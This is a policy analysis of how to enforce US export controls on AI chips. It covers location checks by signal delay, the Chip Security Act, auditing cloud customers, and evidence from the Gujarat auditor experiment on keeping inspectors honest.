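Random returns need no inspectors at the data centre. BIS would pick chips from a central register and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send them to the nearest American embassy, consulate or trade office, which would check them and send them back. BIS could lend the owner a replacement while the chip was away. Avellar and Grunewald would begin in a few places with a high risk of smuggling, such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Their 2026 study takes much of its return scheme from a 2023 paper for CNAS, in which Grunewald and Tim Fist proposed a chip register and random checks.

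Meeting the deadline does not prove that a chip was in the country, because the deadline leaves enough time to bring one back. A flight from southern China to Singapore or Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours, and one person can carry a chip in hand luggage. Avellar and Grunewald suggest making owners use an established courier, but a smuggler could carry the chip across the border first and then have the courier collect it from the right address. Bringing chips back would be difficult if BIS asked for 50 at once and they were scattered across servers that a Chinese customer was using. BIS should therefore make occasional large requests rather than frequent small ones.

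### Locating a chip by signal delay

A signal takes time to travel, so a chip that responds quickly must be close by. Light covers about 200 km of optical fibre in a millisecond. If a reference server in Kuala Lumpur gets a response in 4 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 800 km there and back, and the chip is within 400 km. It can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away, because a response from there would take around 25 milliseconds.

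*Location Verification for AI Chips*, an unsigned technical note informed by interviews with seven academics, describes how a system would verify a chip's location. Someone rents reference servers, or "landmarks", at known places and times signals between them to learn how delay relates to distance on the local network. The chip's owner then opens the firewall to the landmarks. The chip proves its identity with its key, and each landmark sends it about 20 signals and keeps the fastest reply. Each delay gives a circle on the map, and the chip should be where the circles overlap.

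In published tests, this method located computers to within about 100 km, using 80 landmarks in Europe and 450 in the United States. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) located one chip to within 79 km where landmarks were dense, but another only to within 298 km where the nearest reliable landmark was farther away. Errors of either size would be acceptable for a data centre in Malaysia but too large near the Taiwan Strait, which is about 130 km wide at its narrowest.

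A fast reply shows that the chip is near, but a slow one doesn't show that it is in China, since the operator may have added delay or have a bad connection. An operator can't make a signal travel faster than light, but the landmarks' calibration assumes ordinary internet routes, which are slow and indirect, so a private direct cable could make a distant chip seem closer. Calibrating for the fastest possible route would guard against this, but it would make the circles larger and the locations less precise.

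Chips that are where their owner declared them to be will sometimes fail the location check too. Under the calibration method in the technical note, about 5% of measurements would give a circle that excludes the chip's true position. The note therefore advises flagging a chip only after suspicious readings over hours or days. Repetition is only a partial safeguard, because all the chips in a building share the same connections and a routing problem could make thousands of them look suspicious at once.

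The method is cheap compared with the chips it covers. Avellar and Grunewald put the software at less than $1 million and the landmarks at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even at the top of that range, a year of landmarks would cost about as much as 36 eight-chip servers. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper with the same title as the technical note, had estimated less than $1 million to set up a system and run it for several years, so the newer, higher range is safer for planning.

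Its biggest gap is that a chip can't reply until someone installs and connects it. Smugglers who repack servers in a warehouse and send them to China never need to connect them to a landmark. Because of this gap and the danger of stolen keys, "High" seems too favourable a rating against a well-funded smuggler.

### Using remote signals to choose visits

A chip that never replies can still give BIS a lead. If owners had to connect each chip within, say, 90 days of delivery, BIS would know when thousands had missed the deadline. It would not know whether they were in China or waiting for electricity, but an inspector could find out by visiting the address. In the Super Micro case, such a rule could have drawn BIS's attention to the buyer months before the first audit.

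Avellar and Grunewald recommend this kind of layering, with signal delay as the routine check, video for odd results and visits for the most serious doubts. They think BIS would lack resources even if Congress granted the $450 million the administration requested for fiscal 2027.

Using remote signals to choose which sites to inspect could greatly raise the chance of visiting one that is cheating. Suppose one of 200 data centres is cheating and BIS can visit 20 a year. If BIS chooses at random, it has a 10% chance of visiting the right one. Suppose also that there is a 90% chance that remote signals place the cheating site among the 25 most suspicious. Visiting 18 of those 25 would raise the chance to about 65%. BIS should choose the last two sites at random from the other 175, because an operator who had learned to fake the signals would otherwise never be inspected.

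Nvidia has begun to supply such signals through Fleet Intelligence, a tool that uses software on each server to send data to a service Nvidia runs. The tool can help confirm the chips' identity and location during BIS inspections. It was optional when Nvidia first described it in December 2025. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia said on 30 November 2026 it would make the tool mandatory for "neoclouds" (young cloud firms that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia will also make physical checks after delivery.

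This is useful, but the 100,000 chips are a small fraction of those Nvidia has sold, and smugglers' front companies need not be neoclouds. Nvidia has announced no penalties for refusing, and TecnoAndroid notes that it has given no timetable or exact method for checking location. Nvidia would also hold the data about its own customers. BIS should be able to see the raw records, including the list of chips that have stopped reporting, without waiting for Nvidia to decide that something looks wrong.

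### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require such checks by law. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. The version that Avellar and Grunewald quote would direct the Commerce Department to require that advanced AI chips have "mechanisms that implement location verification" before export, using whatever techniques are feasible at the time. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

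The bill has nearly become law as part of the annual defence bill. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include it and two other chip export bills. Eastland reported in Business Standard, citing unnamed sources, that his was the last approval the sponsors needed to attach them to the final text. Both chambers still had to pass the defence bill, and the president had to sign it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for decades, but the White House can lobby for changes until the end. In November the administration had not endorsed the three bills, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*.

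The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, has called the required mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". "Potentially infeasible" is now hard to defend, because researchers have built a basic version for the H100. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, also points out that Nvidia has described location software as technically feasible. "Untested" is fairer, since nobody has published a trial against people trying to defeat such a system at scale.

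Another objection is that foreign customers will buy elsewhere. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), by a congressman who voted in 1998 to treat commercial satellites as munitions, recalls that foreign makers responded by selling satellites without American parts. He warns that the same could happen with chips, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. But American rules already limit what Nvidia can sell in China, so those sales are weak evidence that a Malaysian data centre would reject a better chip because it reports its location. Some buyers may worry that the monitoring software could also spy on them or shut down their chips. Nvidia denies that its chips have kill switches or backdoors, and has published the software's code, which lets customers check at least part of that claim.

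How much the Act would increase physical inspection depends on what Commerce accepts as compliance. Eastland describes the duty as location tracking or inventory monitoring, and ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* predicts that periodic physical inspections will be one of the options. The paper also predicts that most exporters would choose location software instead, but GeoComply sells such software and so has an interest in that outcome. If Commerce does accept inspections, it should specify how large a sample inspectors must draw and require them to switch on the servers they pick, because otherwise an exporter could comply by paying someone to read labels.

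## Auditing what cloud customers use the chips for

A data centre could have all 80,000 of its declared chips in place, each with a genuine electronic identity, and still rent them all to a Chinese AI company. The customer would send its data and code over the internet and download the finished model. The chips would be in the same racks and draw much the same power as if a local university were using them, so inspectors could not identify the customer by counting chips, however accurately they did it.

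An auditor can try to identify a customer from the provider's business records, most of which already exist for billing. Finding out what the customer did with the chips is much harder, and nobody has a reliable method for it yet.

### Who may rent, and how much

Since 19 November 2026, BIS has required a licence to supply AI chips to a data centre outside the United States if the supplier knows that the data centre gives, or will give, certain foreign companies access to more than 12 million TPP. These companies are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or in one of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia. A data centre that starts serving such companies after its chips arrive needs a licence too. WilmerHale points out that American operators get no exception. An American-owned data centre in Malaysia that imported its chips without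 a licence would still need one to rent this much computing power to Chinese companies.

National Law Review calculates that it takes 758 H100s, at 15,832 TPP each, to exceed the limit, or 95 eight-chip servers. It takes only 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s or 223 of its B300s. Running at 40% of their peak speed, 758 H100s would need about 13 months to perform 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the EU's stricter duties begin. The limit is therefore low for a company that wants to train a leading model from scratch, though the same chips could adapt an existing model or run one for many users.

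Because TPP measures speed and not how long the chips are used, a Chinese company would apparently exceed the limit by renting 900 H100s for a week but not by renting 700 for three years, which would provide about 120 times as much computing. An auditor therefore needs to know the largest number of chips a customer could use at once, which a monthly bill may not show.

A provider can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer's computing over several buildings, because BIS adds together "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as sites that share resources, balance workloads and copy data between them, operating as one. A digital link is enough, even without a private cable between the buildings. It is less clear whether BIS would add together two sites that share a login page and a billing system but never work on the same job. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies comment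 on how BIS adds sites together, and that operators consider keeping Chinese customers' computing separate from everyone else's.

According to Holland & Knight, the restriction also applies if a customer from an unrestricted country trains AI models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. An auditor could then find nothing wrong in the customer's ownership records, and would have to ask who received the finished model.

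The older restriction on supplying chips "for" a Chinese company can apply to rentals too. BIS now maintains that the restriction has always covered chips in a data centre where such a company remotely uses more than 50% of the computing. A Chinese company that rented 120 of the 200 H100s in a small data centre could fall under this restriction while using less than 2 million TPP. Many companies read the old rule more narrowly, and BIS has told them to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deals "contestable".

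### The exemption for recommender systems

No licence is needed if the data centre provides the computing only for a "commercial recommender system", which ranks or suggests products, services or content to users. BIS reasons that online shops and social media companies use these systems for purposes that do not pose the same security threat. The system must do nothing else and may not generate new content, and claiming the exemption requires filing a report with BIS.

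This may be the hardest part of the rule to audit. A company such as ByteDance recommends videos and also develops chatbots, so an auditor can't tell from the customer's identity which of the two its rented chips are used for. Modern recommender systems increasingly use the same kind of neural network as chatbots, and a customer could switch the same chips from one to the other overnight. A provider could reduce the risk by putting exempt customers' chips in a separate cluster that runs only approved software. An auditor could then check that the cluster sends rankings to a working shop or app, and that nobody can log in to start a different job.

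### What firms must do, and whether anyone may inspect

BIS leaves most of the checking to the companies that sell chips and servers, which must be able to show how a foreign data centre screens its customers. The screening has to cover who owns the customers, directly or indirectly, and who controls them. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the seller is presumed to know of a prohibited use unless it can resolve the doubt before shipping.

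Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that when a shipment needs no licence, the seller must also tell the recipient that renting more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies would require one, and that the recipient would have to obtain it. Data centres that were already renting out this much have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

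The rule does not appear to give anyone a new right to inspect a data centre. A detailed summary in National Law Review lists duties to obtain licences, send notices, keep customer records and report to BIS, but no power of entry for officials, sellers or outside auditors. BIS therefore still depends on the means of access it already had, such as licence conditions. A seller can write a right of audit into its contract, and would be wise to, because otherwise it has to rely on whatever the data centre's operator chooses to send.

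The seller's check is also limited in time, because what matters is what the seller knew at the time of the transaction. A data centre operator could show an honest customer list in January, receive its chips in March and rent them to a Chinese company in April. The operator would then be breaking the rule, but the seller would have no fixed date to check again. Sellers can ask growing operators regularly because they buy chips often, but an operator that has all the chips it needs could go years without being asked.

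BIS may not be enthusiastic about enforcing the rule either. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. WilmerHale takes this announcement as a sign that the government was divided over issuing it.

### What an auditor would examine

Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) lists questions for companies to ask, including who signed the contract, who really benefits, where the ultimate parent company is based, whether an intermediary is involved, and whether the use has changed since installation. The data centre's staff can answer all of these on a form, but the auditor's job is to test the answers against records the customer did not write.

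The best place to start is the allocation logs, which record which chips each account could use and when. An auditor who starts with the customer files will see only the customers the provider chose to disclose. The number of chips in the logs, including idle ones, should match the physical count. If inspectors counted 80,000 chips and the logs covered 78,000, the 2,000 unlogged chips would be enough for two undeclared customers above the limit.

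The auditor can also use the logs to decide which customers to examine. At a site with 80,000 H100s, no more than 105 customers can have 758 or more at once, so the auditor can examine all of them. A Chinese company could instead use small front companies, but it would need 16 of them with 50 chips each to reach 758. To find them, the auditor should search the whole customer database for accounts that share an address, a bank account or an administrator, then examine a random sample of the small customers in full.

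For each selected customer, the provider should have traced the owners up to named people or a listed parent company. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) recommends this kind of ownership analysis. The auditor should get current extracts directly from the company registers, because a customer can supply an old or forged one. Even an accurate ownership chart can mislead, because an investor with 30% of the shares may control a company through loans, board seats or a private agreement with the other owners. BIS wants the checks to cover control as well as ownership so that Chinese companies can't escape the rule by spinning off a subsidiary.

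The contract shows how many chips the customer has reserved, which can be far more than it has used so far, and whether it may rent them to others. It may also name a guarantor. If a Chinese company has promised to pay the bills of a supposedly independent start-up in Ireland, the auditor should find out why. When the customer has no formal guarantor, bank records show whose account the money came from.

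Network records are useful for finding links between sites and between accounts, but they are much weaker evidence of where a user is. Anyone can route a connection through another country, and the Chinese engineers who reportedly carried hard drives to Malaysia would have appeared in the logs as local users. A login from Shanghai is a good reason to ask questions, but the absence of such logins does little to rule out Chinese use.

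Resellers can defeat all these checks if the auditor stops at the provider's direct customers. Suppose a reseller in Singapore rents 2,000 H100s and sublets them to 40 companies. The provider sees one customer with a Singaporean owner. The rule covers access through an intermediary, so the provider should require the reseller to keep the same files and open them to the same auditor. If the reseller refuses, the auditor should report all 2,000 chips as having unknown users.

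### One customer, three affiliates

Suppose a Chinese AI company wants 900 H100s, which have a combined TPP of about 14.2 million. It sets up affiliates in Singapore, Malaysia and Ireland, and each rents 300 chips from the same provider. Each rental comes to about 4.7 million TPP, so a provider that checked each contract separately would find none above the limit.

Splitting the order shouldn't help the company if the provider knows who owns the affiliates. According to WilmerHale, BIS adds up the access that all restricted companies receive at a site or across linked sites, so even two unrelated Chinese customers with 400 H100s each would take the provider over the limit. The company therefore has to hide its ownership of at least one affiliate. Suppose the Singaporean and Malaysian affiliates disclose their Chinese parent, for a declared total of 9.5 million TPP, and the Irish one claims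 to belong to a businessman in Dublin.

The auditor now has to connect the Irish affiliate with the others. The Irish company register might show that the businessman is a director of 60 other companies, which would suggest that he lends his name for a fee. The allocation logs might show that all three accounts opened in the same week and always grow or shrink together. The Singaporean affiliate might have paid the Irish one's deposit. None of these facts would be conclusive alone, but an honest customer should be able to explain them quickly.

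If the affiliates are training one model together, they also have to exchange data. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the adjustments from a single training step take up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. Heavy, regular traffic between three supposedly unrelated customers would be hard to explain innocently. But developers can train with much less frequent exchanges, and the company might give each affiliate a different job, in which case the network records would show no such traffic.

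A more careful company would use three unconnected providers, so no single provider's auditor could see the whole pattern. BIS could find the pattern by comparing customer lists from many data centres, but the rule leaves those lists with the data centres and, in part, their suppliers. A confidential register of everyone who rents more than, say, 100 H100s would make the comparison possible.

### Checking the computation itself

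Under the American rule, an auditor usually doesn't need to know what the chips calculated, because a Chinese parent company is enough to require a licence whatever the customer uses them for. The exemption for recommender systems does depend on the calculation, and so would most treaties that limit AI training.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper based on existing research and 18 expert interviews, sets out how states might check such limits. An operator would declare its large jobs, including the models, data and code. Inspectors would need their own evidence to test the declarations. This could come from security features inside the chips that log the chips' activity, network taps that copy the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure the power the chips use.

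A secure facility could then repeat a sample of the work. Suppose a customer trains a model on 1,000 H100s for 30 days and saves a copy about every 43 minutes, which divides the training into 1,000 segments. Each time, the customer gives the inspectors a hash, a short string calculated from the copy, so that they can detect any later change to it. The inspectors pick 20 segments at random. For each, the facility loads the copy saved at the start, repeats the training with the declared code and data, and compares the result with the copy saved at the end.

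If a tenth of the segments were false, checking 20 would give about an 88% chance of finding at least one false segment. Those checks would take 14,400 chip-hours, so a facility with 64 H100s could finish in a little over nine days if it ran as efficiently as the original cluster. Both sides would guard the building, and no information except the verdict would leave it.

The results would rarely match exactly. Chips round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order gives a slightly different answer, and these differences can grow over thousands of steps. Inspectors would have to decide how much difference to accept. Baker and colleagues also treat detecting code and data designed to fool a partial rerun as an open problem.

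Even a perfect match would only confirm the declared job. Inspectors would also have to show that the declared jobs accounted for all the computing. At a site with 80,000 H100s, a 1% error in their estimate could let the operator hide 800 chips running all month, which is more than the American limit. Power readings would help show whether supposedly idle chips were working, but researchers still need better ways to predict how much power a given job should use.

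Much of the equipment is also missing. Baker and colleagues call for suitable network taps and sensors, tamper-proof enclosures for servers, and small computing clusters that rival states could secure together. They expect cheats could get around the chip-based and device-based methods until researchers make substantial progress. Their proposals are for jobs that use thousands of chips for several months, so they might not suit a customer who rents 800 H100s for a few weeks.

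Questioning people needs much less preparation. Baker and colleagues recommend interviews and whistleblower programmes, which could start soon. How well they worked would depend on how many people knew about the cheating and how loyal those people were. The engineer who helps a cloud customer start its training job often knows what kind of model it is, so an auditor could learn more from a short interview with that engineer than from a month of power readings.

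### Confidentiality, cost and foreign law

A cloud provider has good reasons to keep its customer files private. The size of a rental can reveal the customer's plans to a competitor, and a chip maker that saw the full customer list could try to sell to those customers directly. An independent auditor could read the files on the provider's premises and send the chip seller only a conclusion, such as the total TPP that Chinese companies can use. BIS would have to agree that this counts as "sufficient information". The auditor should see customers' real names rather than codes.

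Customers are even more protective of their models and data, but an ownership audit doesn't need either. Some chips can encrypt a customer's work so that even the provider can't read it, but the provider still knows who is paying and how many chips they have. A rerun in a secure facility is far more intrusive because the facility must hold a copy of the model. A customer might reasonably refuse unless a treaty or a valuable exemption depended on it.

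Some providers may fear that an auditor would find violations in their old files. If BIS is right about the 50% test, a provider whose data centre has served mainly Chinese customers since 2023 could be handing over evidence against itself. BIS could encourage such providers to open their files by publishing the penalty reductions it will give for self-reporting.

These audits should cost a large provider little compared with its revenue. Checking 105 large customers for two days each at $1,500 a day would cost about $315,000, while 80,000 chips in constant use at $3 per chip-hour would earn about $2.1 billion a year. A provider with 1,000 chips would earn only about $26 million, and would find it harder to pay for specialists in company ownership. Holland & Knight expect a significant burden across the whole supply chain. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data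 Center Projects* (2026) describes the bargain behind this burden, in which data centres carry out checks for the US government in exchange for access to American technology. Small providers could share an auditor, or rent only to customers that an approved auditor has already checked.

Foreign law is a more serious obstacle. European data protection law covers the names of shareholders and directors in a customer's file, so a provider in Frankfurt can't send the file to the United States just because BIS or an American seller asks for it. Under the rule, a data centre that is unable to provide information raises the same presumption as one that refuses. Providers can tell new customers in the contract that auditors will see their ownership records. A local auditor could also read the file in Germany and report only whether the customer has a Chinese owner. BIS would get less detail, but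 an honest data centre would not lose its chip supply for obeying its own country's law.

This compromise is unlikely to work in China. In January 2026, BIS adopted a policy for licensing some chip sales there. The policy, published in the Federal Register, requires the Chinese buyer to screen its customers rigorously and prevent unauthorised remote access. China's restrictions on data and visits make compliance hard to verify after a sale, so BIS could ask for a sample of the customer checks before it approves each new shipment, while the buyer still has a reason to cooperate.

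## How inspectors are appointed and paid

A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can replace one who reports bad news. If companies can shop around, audit firms known for leniency win clients from stricter ones. The "friendly" auditor that prosecutors describe in the Super Micro case would be an extreme example, but ordinary competition for clients can have a similar effect without corruption or conspiracy.

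### The Gujarat experiment

In Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, economists have tested a way to remove this conflict. Since 1996 Gujarat had required heavily polluting factories to hire an audit firm every year. The auditors visited three times, measured pollutants in the factory's smoke and waste water, and sent a report to the factory and to the state's pollution regulator. As safeguards, audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certificates. But the factory still chose and paid the auditor, and hardly anyone checked the auditor's work.

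Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tried a different arrangement with the regulator's help. Their sample was all 473 factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that had to hire a private auditor. A random draw put 233 of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

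- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, or about $900, which covered the cost of the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later. Auditors knew the odds of such a "back-check" but not which readings the engineers would repeat.
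- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average fee stayed the same.

Factories under the old rules reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit. The researchers estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

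Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent back-checkers to a sample of factories audited under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 93% of these factories met the legal limit for dust from their boilers, but the back-checks found that 59% exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' dust readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

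Under the new rules, false reports of this kind fell by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. But 39% of the auditors' dust readings still lay just under the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks, so some auditors still seem to have adjusted their figures. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more violations at the factories that hadn't chosen them, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest firms.

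The factories under the new rules also polluted less. In a survey about six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average. A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary, and for one common measure of organic waste in water it was nearly seven times the legal limit. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

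The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the reductions came mainly from the dirtiest factories. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator reserving its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, for extreme violations. The estimated average reduction also depends partly on a few very high readings from factories under the old rules. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

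About 30% of the factories in each group filed no audit report in a typical year, which could have distorted the comparison of reports. Adjusting for the kinds of factory that filed made little difference to the main result on false reporting.

### Which part of the reform worked

The experiment can't show how much each of the four changes contributed, because every factory under the new rules got all four. The sample was too small to test them separately. Random assignment stopped factories from choosing lenient auditors. Central payment meant that auditors didn't lose money by filing an unfavorable report, and the higher rate covered the cost of real measurements. Back-checks made false reports riskier.

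There is some evidence about two of the parts, accuracy pay and back-checks. When accuracy pay began, reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the factories under the new rules, with no similar jump elsewhere. This suggests that accuracy pay had an effect of its own, although something else could have changed at the same time. When back-checkers began visiting factories under the old rules, firms that had recently had a reading checked reported more accurately at those factories.

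Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts also support one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and write the same false report, and a reputation for leniency would still attract clients if auditors were not randomly assigned. A regulator that adopted only the cheapest part, such as a code of ethics or a higher fee, would have little reason to expect the result seen in Gujarat.

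A related trial in Gujarat tested more frequent inspections instead. According to a grant summary on Grantome, the extra inspections improved compliance only modestly and at a high cost, because the regulator had to inspect and threaten many more factories to get a few to clean up.

The regulator rewrote its audit scheme in 2015. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* says the new guidelines require auditors to be assigned at random, and 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* says auditors receive a predetermined fee. Both organisations were involved in the research, so they have an interest in describing it as a success. India adopted national audit rules in 2025. Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* reports that these rules assign auditors at random, but Policy Circle's *Environment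 Audit Rules 2025* says only that auditors may be assigned this way. The article argues that India also needs pooled payment and strong penalties for false reports.

### Assigning auditors to chip companies

BIS could copy much of this for private audits of server makers, distributors and data centres. It would keep a list of qualified audit firms and, for each audit, exclude any that had recently earned money from the audited company or its affiliates, then pick one of the rest at random. The company could object to a conflict of interest but couldn't choose the replacement. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year when learning a client's books takes a long time, as it probably would at a large cloud provider.

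Back-checks would need to be much faster than in Gujarat. A factory's pollution usually stays similar for ten days, but a smuggler could remove a warehouse full of dummy servers in one night. The second team should arrive within a day, ideally while cameras still cover the exits. If it found dummies that the first auditor had passed, BIS would have to work out whether the auditor had lied or failed to recognise them. It would make sense to cut the auditor's pay in either case, but the auditor's career should end only if they lied.

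A random draw also requires enough auditors. In the first year of the Gujarat experiment, 42 audit firms were available, but few firms today could identify a replica of an eight-chip server. If only three qualified, a smuggler could try to befriend all of them in advance.

### Who pays auditors in global supply chains

Western clothing, toy and electronics brands often send auditors to their suppliers' factories to look for child labour, locked fire exits and unpaid wages. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 of these audits, which one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The average audit listed 6.5 violations.

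| Feature of the audit | Difference in violations reported |
|---|---|
| The supplier or its agent paid, instead of the brand | 8% fewer |
| At least one auditor had inspected the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The best-trained auditor had taken one more training course | About 2% more |
| The team was all women, instead of all men | 6% more |
| The team was mixed, instead of all men | 7% more |
| An auditor had a postgraduate degree | No clear difference |
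| The visit was unannounced | Slightly more, but possibly by chance |

Short and colleagues compared audits of the same factory at different times, so a factory that was always dangerous could not distort the results. They also adjusted for the number of earlier audits, because factories tend to fix problems between visits.

This is still weaker evidence of cause than the Gujarat experiment, because nobody assigned the payer or the auditors at random. Brands usually decided who would pay. Interviews suggested that they did not base the choice on a factory's record, but a brand might have made suppliers pay when it was already less worried about them. There were also no back-checks, so Short and colleagues knew how many violations the auditors reported but not how many existed. They acknowledge that unmeasured factors could explain some of the differences.

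The 8% difference is not directly comparable with the 80% fall in false reports in Gujarat, because the two figures measure different things. One company with a reputation to protect also carried out all the supply-chain audits, and the brands nearly always decided which factories it would audit. A supplier who paid for an audit therefore had less chance to seek out a lenient auditor than a factory owner in Gujarat. This fits the idea that the power to choose an auditor matters more than who pays the fee, although the study did not test that directly.

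The finding about training is the most practical of these for chip inspections. Auditors who had taken seven more courses reported about one more violation per audit, while a postgraduate degree made no clear difference. In a companion study, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) also found that suppliers improved more when their auditors were highly trained. BIS could require auditors to pass a practical test, such as picking replicas out of a row of servers, instead of asking for academic qualifications.

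### How much an inspector must stand to lose

A smuggler can also try to bribe a government officer. The economists Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, considered paying enforcers enough, and monitoring them well enough, to make honesty worthwhile. In a simple version of the argument, an inspector gains nothing from a bribe if:

**p × R ≥ b**

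Here b is the bribe, p is the chance of getting caught, and R is everything the inspector would then lose. R includes future pay above what the inspector could earn elsewhere, the pension, fines, and the losses from going to prison. Many inspectors would refuse a bribe even if they stood to gain from it, but the system has to deter those who wouldn't.

Suppose a smuggler wants an inspector to approve $510 million worth of goods, the value of the servers allegedly diverted in the final rush of the Super Micro case. A bribe of 0.1% of that value would be $510,000. If the chance of getting caught is 10%, the inspector must stand to lose at least $5.1 million to be deterred from taking it.

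| Chance of getting caught | Loss needed to offset a 0.1% bribe ($510,000) | Loss needed to offset a 1% bribe ($5.1 million) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5.1 million | $51 million |
| 20% | $2.55 million | $25.5 million |
| 50% | $1.02 million | $10.2 million |
| 90% | About $570,000 | About $5.7 million |

Pay alone can't offset a multimillion-dollar bribe. If dismissal were the only punishment, an officer with 20 years left to work would need to earn $255,000 a year more than in any other available job to offset a $5.1 million bribe, even without discounting later years. An officer two years from retirement would need $2.55 million a year more. A pension that officers forfeit for corruption would reduce this problem, because older officers would have more to lose, but a smuggler could still offer a larger bribe. At the resale prices Epoch estimates, $510 million worth of smuggled chips could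 bring in at least $255 million above the manufacturer's price, which is 50 times a 1% bribe.

Higher pay also doesn't deter corruption if nobody checks the inspector, because the chance of being caught (p) is then close to zero. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, which found that higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

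Raising p is usually cheaper than raising R. If BIS back-checked a fifth of its visits and the second team recognised a staged site nine times out of ten, p would be 18%, and the loss needed to offset the smaller bribe would fall to about $2.8 million. Back-checking every visit to a buyer with more than $100 million of chips would raise p to 90% for those visits, where bribes are likely to be largest. BIS could then back-check far fewer visits to smaller buyers. A repeat visit might cost tens of thousands of dollars, less than 0.1% of the value of the chips at one of these large buyers.

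The threat of prison increases R for government officers, since a federal official who takes a bribe can face up to 15 years. A private auditor working for a company abroad may risk much less, depending on local law. BIS could require audit firms to deposit a bond, say $2 million, which they would forfeit if one of their auditors took a bribe. Firms would then have a strong reason to supervise their staff.

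### Two signatures

BIS could also require two inspectors to approve a large site independently. If each would need a $510,000 bribe to take the risk, a smuggler would pay just over $1 million. That is only 0.2% of a $510 million order, so the second bribe would deter hardly anyone.

The greater benefit is that the smuggler has to find two corrupt people. If one inspector in ten would take a bribe, the chance that two chosen at random both would is one in a hundred. Each attempted bribe is also risky, because an inspector who refuses can report it. These odds depend on the two inspectors having different supervisors and not knowing in advance who their partner will be. Two colleagues who have shared an office for years might take bribes together, and a junior officer might sign whatever a senior one wrote.

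BIS would find this difficult because it has few export control officers, and most are posted alone. A smuggler would usually know which officer to approach. For the largest sites, BIS could choose a second officer from another post shortly before the visit and fly them in.

If two signatures are required, either inspector could also threaten to withhold approval unless an honest company paid. When one inspector refuses to sign, a third from elsewhere should therefore be called in, so that the refusal doesn't block the shipment indefinitely. Neither safeguard helps if a good replica fools both inspectors.

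### Paying inspectors for what they find

Becker and Stigler's other idea was to give enforcers a share of the money recovered from offenders. A chip inspector might receive 1% of any penalty, or $1 million from a $100 million penalty. An inspector who could earn that much from an honest report would be harder to bribe.

William Landes and Richard Posner replied in *The Private Enforcement of Law* that private enforcement is clearly preferable in fewer areas than Becker and Stigler believed. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* adds the objection that enforcers who earn money from each detection may not want to monitor too closely, because strong deterrence leaves them with fewer offenders to catch. A chip inspector paid this way might also plant evidence, report a broken server as missing, or ignore buyers too small to pay a large penalty.

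Paying auditors for accuracy avoids most of these problems. In Gujarat, auditors earned the bonus when their results matched the back-check, whether or not they reported a violation. Chip auditors could earn a similar bonus for a correct count, even if no chips were missing. Most sites will probably be honest, however, so an auditor who approved everything without looking would match most of the back-checks. Some tests would therefore have to include planted replicas, and missing one should reduce an auditor's pay much more than an ordinary error.

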